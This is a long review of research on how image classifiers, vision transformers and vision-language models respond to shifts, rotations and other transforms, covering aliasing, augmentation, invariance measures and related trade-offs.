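The sixth network, InceptionResNetV2, also reached roughly 30% on small embedded pictures. These rates are averages for a perturbation fixed in advance, and nobody searched for the most damaging shift. Near-ties between two classes do not explain the rates, because in the black frame the probability that the Keras ResNet-50 gave to its top class changed by 9 percentage points on average. The two versions of ResNet-50 share a design, yet one changed its prediction on crops more than twice as often as the other, so details of training or image processing must matter too.

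### Full and partial invariance

Azulay and Weiss distinguish two kinds of invariance to answer the objection that the networks had never trained on small pictures in black frames. A fully shift-invariant classifier gives the same output for any pattern and a shifted copy of it. One example is a classifier that uses only the strength of each spatial frequency in the image, because a shift does not affect those strengths. A partially invariant classifier gives the same output only when the pattern is in its training set or resembles one that is. Their example is a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, trained on shifted copies. It is invariant to shifts of its training patterns, but not necessarily to shifts of different patterns.

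The one-pixel tests rule out full invariance. To test for partial invariance, Azulay and Weiss relied on photographers' tendency to frame the same subject in similar ways. Nearly all of ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers are close-ups with the dog's face in the middle, so the eyes are in much the same place and about the same distance apart. A network can classify all of these pictures correctly while being invariant only to shifts of centred close-ups.

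They scored how typical each of 1,000 new images was by comparing its ResNet-50 features with those of its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. The prediction-change rate was close to zero for the most typical images and approached 30% for the least typical, even though every image was cropped by the same procedure as the training data. Three different networks showed nearly the same pattern.

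This is a correlation, and networks also tend to be less confident about unusual images, so their predictions may flip more easily for that reason alone. Azulay and Weiss checked this and found that one network's confidence also predicts the sensitivity of other networks, but less well than typicality does. They got better evidence by changing the images directly. When they varied the size of the embedded photograph, the prediction-change rate of the newer networks rose from about 10% near the full input size to about 30% near 100 pixels. Random cropping had not prepared the networks for small objects. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos, 2021) explains that its standard settings enlarge an object by up to about 12.5 times in area. They never shrink the photograph inside its frame.

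### The range of transforms used in training

Azulay and Weiss also compared three ways of training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They trained one network without augmentation, another on pictures shrunk and placed at random on a black background, and a third on pictures enlarged and cropped. Each augmentation made predictions steadier under one-pixel shifts, but mainly for pictures at the sizes it had produced during training. The networks showed no sign of having learned a general rule for shifts, even though a shift is the same operation at every size.

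*Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance* (2026) finds the same limit for rotation. It separates test rotations within ±60°, the range the augmentation covered, from larger ones. The baseline model was the strongest within that range, and the proposed method had its advantage outside it. Averaged over all angles, that advantage shrank to 0.68 percentage points. An average over the full circle is therefore a poor measure of performance at unseen angles, because the augmentation covered a third of the circle.

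The limit also applies beyond photographs. *An Exploratory Study into using Machine-Learning for Fast Step-by-step Emulation* (2026) concerns neural networks that imitate a physical simulation of removing blood clots from brain vessels. One network, Erwin, failed on an unseen rotation of the vessels unless the training data contained a very similar one. Augmenting the data with rotations over a range of 1.5 radians (about 86°) was enough for good results. The vessels already pointed in different directions, so the rotated copies together covered every direction.

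One response is to train on the widest possible range, but a wide enough rotation turns a 6 into a 9. Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, propose learning the range from the data. Their method, Augerino, rotates each training image by an angle

$$\phi = \theta\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim U[-1,1]$$

and adjusts the range θ by gradient descent along with the network's weights. A small term in the loss rewards wide ranges. As long as the rotations leave the labels correct, the ordinary loss hardly depends on θ, so this reward widens the range. Once the rotations start to produce false labels, the ordinary loss rises steeply and the widening stops.

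On digits that already appeared at every angle, Augerino learned the full range of rotations and reached 98.9% accuracy. In a second task, the label depended on which of two video-game characters the picture showed and whether it was upright or upside down, and the learned range came close to the correct ±45°. In a third, the label was the angle of a rotated face, and the trained model's predictions changed with the angle, as they should. Augerino also averages its outputs over several transformed copies at test time, so its stability does not come from augmented training alone.

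### Why convolution does not guarantee invariance to shifts

A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so the filter responses shift with the image. Their sum over all positions therefore stays the same, except for effects at the image borders. ResNet-50 ends its feature extractor with an average over all positions. Azulay and Weiss point out that a network built entirely from convolutions and such an average would be fully shift-invariant for any image. Augmentation by shifts would seem unnecessary for a network of this kind.

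Real networks skip positions to save computation. A layer with a stride of 2 keeps only every second response in each direction, which is called subsampling. Suppose a filter responds only when an ear lies exactly at its centre. If the ear moves by one pixel, from a position that the layer keeps to one that it skips, the response disappears.

The sampling theorem from signal processing gives the condition for avoiding this. Samples determine a signal completely only if they are taken at least twice as often as its fastest oscillation. If the responses vary slowly enough, the kept values determine the skipped ones, and the sum no longer depends on where the sampling grid falls. Otherwise, the kept values depend on the grid's position, an error called aliasing. InceptionResNetV2 subsamples by a factor of 60 in each direction, so its design guarantees exact invariance only for shifts by multiples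 of 60 pixels, or one in 3,600 possible shifts.

The textbook cure is to blur before subsampling, because blurring removes fast oscillations. A small numerical example from Azulay and Weiss shows why this works in a linear system and fails in a neural network. It follows a single response through blurring, subsampling and a ReLU, first at position 4 in a row of seven and then at position 3:

| Stage | Response at position 4 | Sum | Response at position 3 | Sum |
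|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before blurring | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
| Blurred with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 16 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 |
| Every second value kept | 0 4 4 0 | 8 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 |
| 5 subtracted, negatives set to 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 |

The two sums are still equal after blurring and subsampling, but the ReLU makes them unequal because its threshold lies between 4 and 6. (The last row of the published table has 6 instead of 1, which would be right if values above the threshold passed through unchanged. The sums differ in either case.) Keeping every second value of the original rows without blurring would also have given 0 0 0 0 and 0 1 0 0, so the ReLU cancels the whole benefit of blurring in this example. Azulay and Weiss show that the same can happen with an ideal blur filter.

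Whether a real network suffers from aliasing depends on its learned weights. Training with random crops may encourage smooth filters that avoid aliasing, since each training image is as likely to appear at one position as at the next, but it doesn't guarantee them, because the loss covers only training images. A network can reduce that loss to zero with filters that work for those images at every shift, even if the same filters don't work for all images.

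### Blurring, denser sampling and wider augmentation

In 2019, Richard Zhang proposed adding the blur to standard networks after they find the strongest response in each neighbourhood and before they discard positions. This improved shift invariance considerably on CIFAR-10, but much less on ImageNet. When Azulay and Weiss tested ImageNet networks with the blur added, a one-pixel shift still changed the prediction about 15% of the time for embedded pictures of an unfamiliar size, and up to 20% of the time for the least typical crops.

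Removing all subsampling works. Azulay and Weiss trained two AlexNet-style networks on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without. Both reached about 80% accuracy, and the one without subsampling was exactly invariant, even for images at sizes it had never trained on. This approach requires more computation because every layer must process the image at full resolution, and they considered it impractical for larger images.

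Alabau-Bosque and colleagues kept the subsampling and averaged responses over all positions. This left some sensitivity to shifts, which rises and falls periodically with the size of the shift. The network merges neighbouring responses within pooling windows. If the shift is a multiple of the window width, the windows cover the same parts of the image as before and the output recovers.

Engstrom and colleagues proposed wider augmentation. They added small pictures on black backgrounds to the training data, and predictions on such pictures became steadier. The CIFAR-10 experiment suggests that this helps with one more type of image but doesn't make the network invariant to shifts in general. Azulay and Weiss also doubt that full invariance is always desirable. If photographers nearly always put a dog's face in the middle, the position of an object carries information about its class, and a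 network that ignores position may lose accuracy.

### Transfer between classes

When a dataset has a few common classes and many rare ones, a network might learn invariance to rotation from the common classes and apply it to the rare ones. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested this on Kuzushiji-49, which contains handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. They cut the training set so that the largest class had 4,828 images and the smallest had five, and rotated each image once by a random angle. They built 30 such datasets, each with a different order of the classes by size.

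Zhou and colleagues measured invariance using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's class probabilities for a test image and those for a rotated copy. This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The networks were far less invariant for small classes than for large ones. The same was true for changes in background brightness or stroke thickness.

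Small classes also contain fewer different characters, which alone might explain the result. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave every class the same number of original images and varied only the number of transformed versions. The trend remained, so the variety of transforms within a class must be the main cause. Showing the network images from small classes more often made it somewhat more invariant, but a clear gap remained because repeating five rotated characters adds no new angles.

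Ordinary augmentation avoids this problem for rotation because it rotates every image in every class by a new angle at each step. It cannot avoid the problem for changes that no simple program can produce, such as a new background. For these, Zhou and colleagues trained a generative model on all classes together, without class labels, to produce realistic variations of an image, and then used it to augment the small classes. Networks trained this way were more invariant and more accurate on small classes. Zhou and colleagues did not apply the method to rotation because they knew of no generative model of this type that had learned rotation.

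### Variation already in the data

Photographs of the same object already differ in position, size and light, so some of a network's invariance may have nothing to do with augmentation. Bouchacourt and colleagues separated the two by training networks on ImageNet with and without random crops and flips. They measured the invariance of the features φ to a transform t as

$$\mathrm{Inv} = 1 - \frac{d\big(\varphi(x),\,\varphi(t(x))\big)}{b}$$

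where d is the distance between two lists of features and b is its value for two unrelated images. A score of 1 means that the transform leaves the features unchanged, and a score of 0 means that it moves them as far as swapping in another photograph would.

Training made both ResNet-18 and a vision transformer more invariant to shifts, even without augmentation. Adding augmentation increased this invariance only slightly more and hardly affected invariance to scaling. Training reduced the features' invariance to rotation and shear. ImageNet's photographs are mostly upright, so relying on orientation doesn't hurt a network's performance in training.

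In the same study, random crops raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 63.5% to 70.1%, and random shifts alone raised it to 69.1%. Augmentation changed the measured invariance only a little, so better accuracy on new images is weak evidence that a network has become invariant to the transforms it trained on.

### Vision transformers

Vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in much of image recognition, do all their subsampling in the first step. They cut the image into square patches, typically 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Moving the image by one patch width shifts the tokens by one position, but moving it by three pixels changes the content of every patch. Researchers train many of these models on far larger collections than ImageNet, hoping that variety will produce the invariance that augmentation did not.

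Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested this with shifts like those from turning a camera slightly, in which one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new one enters on the other side. They measured how often a random shift changed the predicted class on 1,000 ImageNet images:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Changed by a 1-pixel shift | Changed by a 9-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
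| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 5.5% | 8.4% |
| ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network | 83.5% | 2.1% | 3.7% |
| OpenCLIP, trained on two billion images | 69.3% | 5.6% | 9.5% |
| DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels | 84.1% | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| AFC, an alias-free convolutional network | 74.9% | 1.0% | 3.4% |

The rate for ResNet-50 is close to the 6% that Azulay and Weiss measured on crops with the PyTorch version. DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-L changed their predictions less than half as often. Scale alone does not explain this improvement, because OpenCLIP was no steadier than ResNet-50. That comparison is imperfect, since OpenCLIP's labels came from nearest neighbours instead of a trained final layer. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure of about 40% for one-pixel shifts, but this counts images whose nearest neighbour in feature space changes under the worst such shift, and labels change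 much less often.

Shifman and Weiss also propose a remedy that needs no retraining. Their method scores every possible crop of the image with a fixed formula and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the network. When the image shifts by a pixel, the same crop usually scores highest, so the network receives identical input. Even a random filter works as the formula, since it does not have to find the object. For DINOv2, the method cut the prediction-change rate from 2.4% to 0.5% but also lowered accuracy from 84.1% to about 82.5%.

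Michaeli and Soudry (*Alias-Free ViT*, 2025) changed the architecture instead. They replaced the single cut into patches with several smaller steps and removed fast oscillations before each one. They also used attention that sums over positions before combining tokens, so moving all tokens together leaves the sum unchanged. They tested cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. These shifts changed the standard small model's prediction 8.6% of the time and the alias-free version's 0.5% of the time, at nearly the same accuracy (82.0% and 81.8%).

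A less computationally demanding alternative, which chooses the sampling grid to suit each image, never changed its prediction under whole-pixel shifts but did so 6% of the time under half-pixel shifts. The alias-free model took 487 hours to train, compared with 69 for the standard one. The alias-free model's near-perfect stability depends on shifts that wrap around, which cameras do not produce. It also outperformed the other transformers under realistic shifts, but without the same guarantee.

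In tasks that label every pixel, the patch grid matters most near the edges of objects. Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, ran the same model with the grid in four positions, realigned the outputs and averaged them. For DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, this raised the segmentation score on street scenes from 52.9 to 53.5 out of 100 and took about four times as long. Averaging over ordinary shifts of the image gave 53.2, so at most half of this small gain comes from the choice of grid positions.

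Rotation is still a much larger problem than shifts. In *What DINO saw* (2026), a simple classifier on top of DINOv2's features labelled each part of a photograph. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.762 for normal images and 0.760 after a cyclic shift. After a quarter turn it fell to 0.456, even though the test rotated the features back before classifying them. This fits Bouchacourt and colleagues' finding that training on mostly upright photographs reduces invariance to rotation.

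### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. The developers of the best-known models disclose little about training data or augmentation, so tests of these models show how stable they are but not why.

In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked visual question answering models short questions, most with two possible answers, about photographs. They checked whether each answer changed when they shifted the image horizontally and cyclically by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by 30° in either direction, or shrank it to 90% of its size. For shifts, the table lists separately the share of shifted copies whose answer changed and the share of images for which at least one of eight shifts changed the answer.

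| Model | Shifted copies with a changed answer | Images affected by any shift | Rotated copies with a changed answer | Answers changed by scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% | 8% | 8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 11% | 7% | 2% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5% | 14% | 16% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% | 8% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% | 8% | 6% |

The changes are concentrated in a minority of images. If each shift had independently changed Qwen's answers 6% of the time, eight shifts would have affected 39% of the images rather than the observed 17%. The affected images are mostly ones on which the model has low confidence. Qwen answered 79% of all questions correctly, and 88% of the stable ones, the 71% whose answer no visual perturbation changed. This implies an accuracy of about 56% on the rest, not far above guessing. Some of the changes for GPT-4o and Gemini may be unrelated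 to the shift, because hosted models can give different answers to identical requests.

Measuring accuracy alone would miss much of this instability. *SmoothShift* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and two newer models, Qwen3.5-4B and InternVL3.5-4B, under cyclic shifts and found that clean accuracy stayed comparatively stable.

Larger rotations cause more damage, though it is harder to say how much. Shin, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Relations Break*, asked three commercial models how objects in a picture relate to each other, first with the picture upright and then after a quarter turn clockwise:

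| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reefknot, multiple choice | 88.5% → 82.6% | 86.1% → 80.9% | 80.1% → 73.3% |
| R-Bench, yes or no | 80.2% → 78.5% | 76.0% → 48.9% | 79.7% → 72.7% |
| MMRel, yes or no | 89.8% → 58.8% | 90.9% → 53.3% | 64.0% → 30.5% |

A quarter turn can change the literal answer to "Is the cup to the left of the plate?", and a model that then describes the picture as it appears is marked wrong. Shin and colleagues argue that people mentally turn the picture upright and that models should do the same. Claude scored 30% on yes-or-no questions, well below the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests a problem of this kind or a problem with how replies were scored. The drops of five to seven points on Reefknot are a more believable measure of lost stability, although that benchmark also includes some questions about orientation.

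DeepSeek-Janus 7B, one of the smaller models in the same study, scored exactly 64.66% on R-Bench at all three orientations tested. This is most likely because it gave almost every question the same answer, which would mean it was insensitive to the picture rather than usefully invariant.

Shin and colleagues found that turning an image upright before giving it to GPT-5.1 worked much better than telling the model how the image had been rotated, which barely improved accuracy. When a small separate network detected and corrected the orientation, GPT-5.1 scored 95.0% on Reefknot's multiple-choice questions about actions, compared with 95.4% on the original images. The network detected the orientation correctly more than 99% of the time, but it only had to recognise quarter turns.

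Familiarity with the type of image seems to matter for these models too. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed them pairs of images and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. This tests whether a model can recognise a rotation, not whether it gives the same label to a rotated image. GPT-5.2 recognised 99% of the true pairs among photographs and 85% among sketches. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 85% and 73%, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model, recognised 55% and 15%.

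GPT-5.2 recognised 70% of the true pairs of handwritten characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare, and Gemini recognised 55%. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on familiar content than on geometry. The results for printed letters in Times New Roman, which must be among the most familiar shapes in any training set, only partly support this. Gemini's overall accuracy was higher on these letters than on the 50 scripts (89% against 77%), but GPT-5.2's was not (74% against 76%).

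## Stable predictions and invariant features

Most of the tests so far compare a network's predictions before and after a perturbation. Step 3 of the argument is the stronger claim that the features also stay the same. This matters most to engineers with few labelled images for a new task, because they often keep a trained feature extractor and replace only its final layer.

### How a final layer hides changes in the features

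Suppose a network computes two features, one for how cat-like an image is and one for how far it is tilted. An upright cat has the features (3, 0), and the same cat rotated has (3, 5). If the "cat" score is the first feature, it is 3 for both images, even though the tilt feature changes by 5. Someone then trains a new final layer to detect sleeping cats, using a few pictures in which the sleeping cats happen to be tilted. The new layer may give weight to the tilt feature, in which case rotating a picture will change its predictions.

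In real networks, the features can change in many ways without changing the final layer's scores. The layer multiplies the features by a matrix of weights W, so a change Δ in the features leaves every score unchanged if WΔ = 0. In ResNet-50, W has 1,000 rows (one per class) and 2,048 columns (one per feature), so the features can move in at least 2,048 − 1,000 = 1,048 independent directions without affecting any score.

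An output can also stay the same when a feature it depends on changes, as long as another feature compensates. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two input numbers, x and y, and a perturbation that swaps them. The features are (2x, y), and the final layer computes a quarter of the first feature plus half of the second. For the input (1, 3), the features are (2, 3) and the output is 2. For (3, 1), they are (6, 1) and the output is still 2. The whole function is the average of x and y, so the output is invariant to the swap even though the features are not.

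Exactly invariant features do guarantee a stable prediction. If they are only approximately invariant, the guarantee depends on how far the winning class leads. For two classes with weight vectors w₁ and w₂ and scores s₁ and s₂, the lead can change by at most

$$|\Delta(s_1 - s_2)| \;\le\; \|w_1 - w_2\|\,\|\Delta\varphi\|$$

If the difference between the two weight vectors has length 2 and the features move by 0.3, the lead can shrink by up to 0.6. A lead of 3 would survive this shift, but a lead of 0.5 might not.

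### Identical predictions from different features

Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, turns this observation into a general rule. Many combinations of a feature extractor and a final layer produce exactly the same predictions, and the set of all such combinations is called a fiber. Predictions establish a property of the features only if every combination in the fiber has that property. Unless the allowed networks are restricted in some way, invariance fails this test. Take any invariant features φ(x), append a number q(x) that changes under the perturbation, and let the new final layer c′ ignore it:

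$$\varphi'(x) = (\varphi(x),\, q(x)), \qquad c'(u, v) = c(u)$$

The predictions are identical for every input, but the new features are not invariant.

Sevetlidis tried this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 512 features, appending several sets of extra numbers. One set came from a small network trained to encode which transform an image had undergone, and the others were histograms of colours and edge directions. Accuracy stayed at 93.13% and no prediction changed, as the construction guarantees, but two measures of the features did change. One is the accuracy of a probe, a linear classifier that predicts from the features which transform an image has undergone. The other is the distance the features move under a transform, divided by the length of the original feature vector.

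| Features | Probe accuracy | Change in distance, rotation | Change in distance, crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.5% | – | – |
| With learned transform code | 79.1% | +0.054 | +0.138 |
| With edge histogram | 60.3% | +0.024 | +0.001 |
| With colour histogram | 62.5% | −0.037 | −0.004 |

Adding the colour histogram made the features look more invariant to rotation, even though the original 512 moved as much as before. Rotating a picture hardly changes its colours, so the histogram lengthened the feature vector without adding much movement. Padding the vector with features that barely change under rotation could therefore produce a good invariance score.

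These networks are artificial, since nobody would append features for a final layer to ignore, and they don't show how often ordinary training produces something similar. In a second experiment, which is more informative about this, Sevetlidis trained networks in five ways on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land and water birds against land or water backgrounds, and chose versions with similar performance. Their average accuracies ranged from 87.7% to 89.0%, but the average distance their features moved under transforms ranged from 0.278 to 0.444. The features moved least in a network that passed them through a narrow layer. An explicit penalty on differences between augmented copies reduced the distance from 0.387 to 0.326, but that reduction is within the variation between runs.

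Identical predictions imply identical features if the final layer is injective, meaning that it never gives the same output for two different sets of features. A layer that turns 2,048 features into 1,000 scores cannot be injective over all possible features, so in practice one has to measure the features themselves.

### The deviation measure of Kvinge and colleagues

Kvinge and colleagues measure feature invariance for a finite group of transforms, such as the four quarter turns, in four steps:

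1. Apply every transform g in the group G to an image x and compute the features φ(gx) of each copy.
2. Average these features to get a central point, φ̄(x).
3. Compute how far each copy's features lie from that point, and average the distances over all copies and all images in a test set D.
4. Divide by M, the average distance between the features of different images.

As a formula, the deviation is

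$$\text{deviation} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x,\,g}\,\|\varphi(gx)-\bar\varphi(x)\|}{M}$$

where the mean runs over every image x in D and every transform g in G. Zero means exact invariance on the test images. Suppose the four quarter turns of a picture have the features (4, 1), (4, 3), (6, 1) and (6, 3). Their average is (5, 2), and each copy lies √2 ≈ 1.41 from it. If different pictures are typically 10 apart, the deviation is 0.14.

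Step 4 is needed because the copies' distance from their average depends on the scale of the features. If we multiply every feature by 10 and divide the final layer's weights by 10, the network computes exactly the same predictions. The copies' distance from their average grows from 1.41 to 14.1, but the distance between different pictures also grows, from 10 to 100, so the deviation is still 0.14. The division also lets us judge whether a movement is large enough to cause confusion. If different pictures were only 2 apart, the original scatter of 1.41 would give a deviation of 0.71, and a rotated cat could easily end up closer to some other picture than to the upright cat.

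If rotation scattered an image's features as widely as swapping in unrelated images would, eight rotations would give a deviation of roughly √(7/16) ≈ 0.66 rather than 1 in a space with many dimensions, because points lie closer to their own average than to one another. Bouchacourt and colleagues' score also divides by the distance between unrelated images, but it avoids this problem by comparing each copy with the original image instead of the average.

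### What augmentation does to the features

Kvinge and colleagues applied their measure to small convolutional networks trained on randomly rotated MNIST digits. They compared ten ordinary networks, which had to learn rotation from the augmented data, with ten whose layers have built-in symmetry under 45° rotations. All 20 classified over 98% of the test digits correctly. The deviations of the features and of the output probabilities, computed on 50 test images and eight rotations, fell during training. Augmented training had therefore made both more stable, though the networks with built-in symmetry were more stable still.

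The ordinary networks' invariance seems to arise in the last layers, and they did not achieve it by imitating the built-in design. In a rotation-equivariant layer, rotating the image rotates each map of filter responses by the same angle. Apart from a small jump at the start, training did not increase this kind of equivariance in any layer. Kvinge and colleagues also looked for filters that were rotated copies of other filters, which the built-in design contains, and found no sign of them.

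Lin and colleagues seem at first to disagree, because affine augmentation raised equivariance in their experiment. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, with and without rotations of up to 15°, shifts of up to 5% and scalings between 0.9 and 1.1. They tested it on the same range of transforms. In the deepest layer, augmentation raised the equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62 and the invariance score from about 0.28 to 0.41.

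Lin and colleagues' method, SEIS, pairs spatial patterns in the responses to the original images with patterns in the responses to the transformed images, choosing pairs that are as strongly correlated as possible. The equivariance score is the average correlation over all pairs. The invariance score also multiplies each correlation by the similarity of the two patterns, so it is high only if the information stays in the same place. For equivariance, SEIS thus requires only that a linear rule can recover the information. Kvinge and colleagues require each map to turn with the image, and a network can easily meet the first condition without meeting this one.

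An invariance score of 0.41 is also far from the maximum of 1, even for the transforms used in training. Another experiment in the same paper gives 0.34 for the deepest layer of a ResNet-18 after standard training, so some of the difference between 0.28 and 0.41 may come from the training run or its settings. The scores describe response maps before the network averages them over all positions, which can remove much of the remaining sensitivity to shifts. In a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, augmentation raised invariance at the encoder's last layer from about 0.09 to 0.18.

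Kvinge and colleagues tested whether learned invariance extends to unfamiliar images by rotating noisy digits, blurred digits, digits with inverted brightness, characters from other alphabets and greyscale photographs. On all of these, the features of augmentation-trained networks were far more invariant to rotation than those of untrained networks. Networks with built-in symmetry were more invariant still, but the additional gain was small by comparison. Kvinge and colleagues conclude that learned invariance generalises "mildly".

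This is evidence about a familiar perturbation on unfamiliar images. It doesn't mean that the features became invariant to noise or blur, which would be a result about step 4. It's also unclear how much of the benefit came from augmentation, because the comparison was with untrained networks and training on upright digits might have produced some of it too. An appendix compares networks with and without rotation augmentation, using satellite pictures of ships. It reports lower deviations for the networks without augmentation but presents this as confirmation that the measure works, so the wording is probably reversed.

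The ranking of networks can depend on how distance is measured. When Kvinge and colleagues compared only the directions of the feature vectors, ordinary networks ranked as more invariant than those with built-in symmetry. Without the division by M, the networks with built-in symmetry again ranked as more invariant. Rotated copies of an image were closer together in the networks with built-in symmetry, while different images were further apart in the ordinary networks. Both effects can lower the deviation, but only bringing the rotated copies closer together makes the features themselves steadier.

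### Constant functions and untrained networks

A feature extractor cannot achieve a low deviation by returning the same numbers for every image. All distances between features would be zero, including M, so the deviation would be 0/0, which is undefined. Features that respond only weakly to changes in the image have no advantage either, because shrinking all distances by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged.

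Output measures often lack this protection. Kvinge and colleagues measure output invariance as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities for each rotated copy and the average probabilities over all copies, without normalizing it. On this measure, networks with random weights were far more invariant than either kind of trained network, even though their features were the least invariant. Kvinge and colleagues suspect this is because untrained networks respond little to their input.

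Two invented networks illustrate how this can happen. Both classify an upright cat and a rotated one, with "cat" and "dog" as the only classes. The untrained network gives "cat" probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the trained network gives it 0.99 and 0.95. The average divergence is 0.0002 for the untrained network and 0.0075 for the trained one, so the untrained network appears 37 times as stable. But its predicted class changes from cat to dog, while the trained network classifies both images correctly.

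A stability score therefore needs to be paired with a second measure, such as accuracy or the distance between the features of different classes, that falls when a network stops responding to changes that matter.

### When the loss compares the copies

Some training methods, unlike ordinary augmentation, directly compare altered copies of an image. SimCLR, for example, trains a network without labels by pulling together the features of two altered versions of the same image and pushing apart those of different images. Kvinge and colleagues tested four ResNets with mirror images, and the one trained with SimCLR had clearly the most invariant features. DINO, which also uses no labels but has a different loss, showed no such advantage.

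The difference also has physical consequences in a robot controller. In *PICA-WAM*, Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026) study world action models, which predict the next frames of video and the robot's movements from a view of the scene. The models have separate chains of layers for video and actions, and the action layers receive the video features at every stage. Zou and colleagues trained one such model, Fast-WAM, in three ways: on clean recordings, on augmented recordings, and on augmented recordings with an extra alignment term. This term pulls the action features for a perturbed scene towards those that a slowly updated copy of the model computes for the clean scene.

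The augmentation combined weak Gaussian noise (σ = 0.015) with changes of colour and brightness, rotations of up to 8°, slight cropping, blur and fog. Zou and colleagues rendered the same simulated scene with and without a perturbation. They calculated sensitivity by dividing the distance between the two sets of features by the distance between features from two different moments of the same task. A sensitivity of 1 means the perturbation moves the features as far as real progress in the task does. The first three rows below cover glass blur and new lighting, backgrounds and camera positions, using features from layer 8. The last row is the average success rate on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, under five kinds of visual change.

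| | Clean training | Augmentation | Augmentation and alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of video features | 0.755 | 0.655 | 0.455 |
| Sensitivity of action features | 0.486 | 0.189 | 0.075 |
| Drift of the robot's hand | 16.4 mm | 11.2 mm | 6.2 mm |
| Success rate | 69.6% | 79.0% | 83.1% |

Augmentation helped on every row, most of all in the action features. In video layers 21 to 25, however, the augmented model was *more* sensitive to these perturbations than the model trained on clean recordings. To test whether this affected the robot's movement, Zou and colleagues took a clean scene, replaced the video features of only these layers with those from the perturbed scene, and recomputed the movement. The augmented model's movement changed 84% as much as that of the model trained on clean recordings, so the sensitivity that remained after augmentation did affect the output. With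 alignment, the movement changed 35% as much.

The model has to predict the future frames of a noisy or tinted video as noisy or tinted, so its video features must keep that information. Full invariance in these layers would conflict with half of the model's task. This explains why aligning the action features worked better than aligning the video features (83.1% against 81.6%). The experiment cannot isolate the effect of noise or rotation, because the augmentation also included other changes, and the test lighting was not entirely new to a model trained with changes in brightness. The experiment is still direct evidence that augmentation can make a model's behaviour considerably more stable while some of its features become less stable.

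### Invariance that removes needed information

Invariance can be harmful when the perturbation changes the correct answer for some inputs, as when a rotation turns a 6 into a 9. If every 9 were an upside-down 6 and all ten digits were equally common, a classifier exactly invariant to rotation could correctly label at most half of the 6s and 9s taken together, so its overall accuracy could not exceed 90%. Kvinge and colleagues left the 9s out of their rotated digits to avoid this confusion. In practice, most people don't write a 9 as an upside-down 6, which is presumably how Augerino reached 98.9% accuracy on digits at every angle.

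Networks can also become too invariant without any augmentation. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier whose final numbers determine the input exactly, so it can run backwards. Of these numbers, 1,000 are the class scores, and the rest don't affect the prediction. They combined the class scores of one ImageNet photograph with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network in reverse. For almost any pair, the resulting picture looked like the second photograph but had exactly the class probabilities of the first.

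Some collisions are inevitable, because 1,000 scores cannot distinguish all possible arrangements of many more pixel values, but it is surprising that the pictures look close to natural. The network classified images about as well as ResNet-18, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. A gradient-based search also produced similar pictures, with nearly the same scores, for an ordinary ResNet-152. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem to the cross-entropy loss, which encourages a network to use enough evidence to identify the class but does not encourage it to use the rest. If fur texture alone identifies the cats in the training set, the network can classify them without using their shape.

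Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that deliberately increasing stability can make this worse. They examined an MNIST classifier with a mathematical guarantee for 87% of test digits. Its predictions on these digits are correct and stay the same under any adversarial change that alters no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a change can turn black into 0.4 and white into 0.6, which leaves little of the original contrast.

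To exploit this, they looked for training digits of a different class that closely resembled a test digit after small shifts and rotations, then altered the test digit toward them within the limit. They then asked people to label the results. People gave a new label to 37% of the digits altered by the automatic method and 88% of those altered by hand. The guaranteed classifier mostly kept its original label, so it agreed with people on only 60% of the first set and 12% of the second. Among the classifiers they tested, the more robust ones disagreed with people more often.

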